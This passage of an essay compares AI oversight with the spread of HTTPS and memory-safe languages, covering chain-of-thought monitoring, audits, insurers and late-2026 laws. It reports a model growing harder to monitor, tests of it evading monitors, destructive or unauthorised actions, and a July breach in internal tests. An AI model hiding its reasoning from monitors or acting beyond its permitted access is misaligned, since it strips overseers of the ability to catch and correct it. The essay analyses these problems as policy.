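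This puts debate closer to memory safety in 2003, when Microsoft had no practical replacement for C++ in Windows, than to HTTPS in 2015. AI developers responded to the incidents of 2026 much as Microsoft did to the worms, by strengthening what they already had. More alarm in 2003 would not have produced Rust immediately. Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, began it as a personal project in 2006, and it reached a stable version nine years later. If debate needs a similar period of research, neither a bigger incident nor a cheaper model would put it into routine use next year.

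### Models that become harder to monitor

A site owner can redesign every page without weakening the encryption, and the Rust compiler applies the same checks to small and large programs. Chain-of-thought monitoring is different because the model being monitored writes the text that the monitor reads.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol in ordinary use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour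 as Sol did.

If a model is less likely to write down anything incriminating, a monitor that reads its reasoning may raise fewer flags even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. OpenAI also tested Astra's actions and found fewer that were destructive or unauthorised, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. Still, a fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour in Astra than it would have been in Sol.

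OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. It also added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". Spending more on monitoring as it becomes less reliable is reasonable here, because few tasks involve a model that is trying to hide, and the monitor still catches ordinary misbehaviour.

Engineers have also had to replace HTTPS's ciphers and key sizes several times as computers got faster and mathematicians found new attacks. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. The attack takes too much computing to be practical. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports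 that the White House sees no "immediate and widespread threat" from recent discoveries.

If a cipher fails, sites can often switch to another without abandoning HTTPS, because the browser and server agree on a cipher at the start of each connection. AI developers have no equally good substitute for readable reasoning. Probes may become one, but so far developers mostly use them as a first filter.

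### What an outsider can check

A browser checks a site's certificate on every connection, in a fraction of a second, for the person who would be harmed if the site were fake. Chatbot users can't check how the developer supervised the model, because its answers could be the same whether the developer held many debates during training or none. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes and on whom it allows to inspect its work.

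System cards can contain bad news, as Astra's did, but the developer writes them. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting about his company's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A reader can't tell from a system card which tests the developer ran but left out, or whether the monitors were switched on in a particular week.

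An auditor with access to the company's records could find out about the monitors. Say the company has promised to monitor every run in which its strongest models use tools. The auditor picks 300 runs at random and finds a monitor on each one. By the same arithmetic as before, more than 99% of runs probably had one. The gap could still be in the remainder. If security evaluations make up 0.5% of the runs and none of them has a monitor, the chance that the sample includes no evaluations is

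$$0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$$

so the auditor would overlook them more than one time in five. Evaluations were the gap at OpenAI and Anthropic in July. An auditor who took a separate sample from each kind of activity would find it easily, but would first have to know that the category existed.

Such an audit shows whether a developer keeps its promises but reveals much less about whether those promises are good enough, so a developer that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

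Embedded evaluators could learn more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes giving them "employee-like access", which might let them hear about an alert that staff had dismissed, such as OpenAI's in June. But they would have the same tools as the company's own researchers, so they couldn't establish that a monitor would catch a model that is better at hiding than anyone expects.

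Writing about the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who checks the auditors. (She runs an assessment firm that sells AI audits.) HTTPS had the same problem, because sites choose and pay the CA that checks them and might prefer a careless one. Browser makers responded by no longer trusting CAs that broke the rules. They dropped the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011, after an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates for Google and others. In 2017 Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates because the company had issued some of them improperly, and Symantec sold the business to DigiCert. Public logs of certificates helped outsiders spot those that should not have been issued.

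An auditor that approves a careless AI developer faces no comparable consequence yet. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from June 2026, would require each leading developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

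### Who could play the browser's part

Browser makers had power over site owners because visitors needed a browser to reach a site and the browser could detect whether the site used HTTPS. No company has the same power over AI developers, although several have part of it.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power that developers use to train their models, and sell access to the finished models. They could refuse to sell any model that lacked a recent audit. But they have also invested in the developers they would be policing, and Google makes its own leading models. A company with its own data centres, like Meta, could train a model without their permission.

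Large customers can require monitoring in their contracts. A bank might insist that a monitor watch every agent that accesses its systems, and a government could require the same for all its agencies, much as the White House did with HTTPS. These customers would mainly be protecting themselves, though. The July breach happened in an internal test, and Hugging Face was an outsider to it. Contracts are therefore likely to improve monitoring of products more than monitoring of training and evaluation.

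Insurers could charge less to developers with good monitoring, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But insurers base the sprinkler discount on records of how many losses sprinklers prevent, and AI has had too few serious incidents to show how many losses monitoring prevents. The worst AI accidents could also cost more than any insurer can pay.

Courts and prosecutors might do some of this work instead. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed them. If an AI agent caused serious damage, a court might ask why its developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did. On 3 December the US Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes. The guidance emphasises ongoing monitoring and independent testing,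 among other things, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

AI developers also compete for a limited number of researchers, a pressure that small site owners hardly faced. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates name the practice to please their new employer. Amodei's account also flatters Anthropic, and it doesn't show that the other companies adopted any such practice.

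### What the laws require

Governments are the only gatekeepers that could demand access to any developer's training records. These are the main measures in early December 2026:

| Measure | Force | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, mostly from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports, yearly independent audit |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary, from January 2027 | Independent organisations that assess AI systems |
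| California AB 1405 | Rules for auditors | State registry with standards for independence |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with powers to enforce it since August 2026 | Model testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal controls and review team, outside auditor, board committee |

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, and the law takes effect in two stages (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The audits apply to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must be independent and experienced, and the developer must provide all the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). Each developer's framework must also cover the risks of using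 its models internally (summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). That could matter a good deal, since the July incidents began in companies' own tests.

Law firms differ somewhat on how much the audits matter. Cooley (2026) considers them a significant change because developers will have to show that their processes work as intended. Akerman points out that the law doesn't let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. Auditors only check whether developers follow their own stated protocols, and the public has to judge the rest. Both are right, because a developer will have to prove that it follows its protocols, even if those protocols are weak.

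California's two laws build up the supply of auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, with requirements for their expertise and methods. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 adds the registry. A 2025 version of AB 1405 set minimum standards for any AI audit that a state law requires, according to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025). These standards would therefore matter more if California later made audits compulsory.

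The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, test them itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test these models and reduce serious risks, but lets them choose how. An accompanying voluntary code of practice includes ways to make chain-of-thought reasoning transparent among its examples of emerging safety measures, but companies that sign the code don't have to use them.

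The White House accord is a single page (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) and voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December the signatories agreed that by the end of the month they would hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment, including whether models get into technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. The monitoring process covers the kind of behaviour that caused the July breach, but each company chooses its own monitors.

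None of the five measures requires a particular technique, such as chain-of-thought monitoring or debate. By contrast, the White House could order federal agencies in 2015 to adopt HTTPS and HSTS by a deadline because both were finished. A law that required developers to use debate today would impose a method that may not work, and one that required chain-of-thought monitoring could commit them to a method that is getting weaker.

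Lawmakers could require a result instead, such as catching a certain share of planted misbehaviour. OpenAI's November proposal that developers show they can still monitor their models is one example. But somebody would have to decide what to plant, how much a monitor must catch, and who runs the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques an earlier OpenAI policy proposal and finds that the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the proposal depends on mostly don't exist yet, and that governments would have to create much of this.

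Federal law may change in 2027. So far, the government has mostly asked for cooperation. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June executive order sought about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft. Two members of Congress have circulated a draft bill that would have the government license auditors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) goes further, with principles for legislation that include letting the government block unsafe models. Democrats won both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what they will do about AI, and that states may move faster.

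### A handful of developers

The small number of companies involved is the best reason to expect AI oversight to spread faster than HTTPS did. Popular sites took years to move to HTTPS, while six companies signed the White House accord in a day. Signing is easier than putting oversight in place, but an AI developer is also more like WordPress.com than like one of the bloggers there, because a monitor it adds to its own systems can cover every customer's tasks without the customers doing anything.

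Developers also bear more of the harm themselves than a small shop without HTTPS did. OpenAI lost weeks of training after the Hugging Face breach and had to explain itself to customers and the government.

The trouble is that a developer may still bear too little of it. Suppose that a serious incident would do $1 billion of damage, $200 million of it to the developer, and that better monitoring would cut the yearly chance of one from 5% to 1%. The monitoring is worth

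$$0.04 \times \$1{,}000 \text{ million} = \$40 \text{ million}$$

a year to everyone together, but only $8 million to the developer. If it costs $20 million, the developer has a financial reason to do without it, unless a law or an important customer makes up the difference. The gap grows with the size of the accident, because a company can't lose more than everything it has.

The number of developers may not stay small either. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and embedded evaluators, but that these measures don't suit the many small custom models inside other companies. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. An exemption like the one in Illinois, for developers below $500 million in revenue, answers much of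 this complaint, but it also exempts some models that anyone can download and modify. Once a model's files are public, its developer can't keep a monitor attached to it, so everyone who runs a copy would have to decide whether to use one, much as site owners once did with HTTPS.
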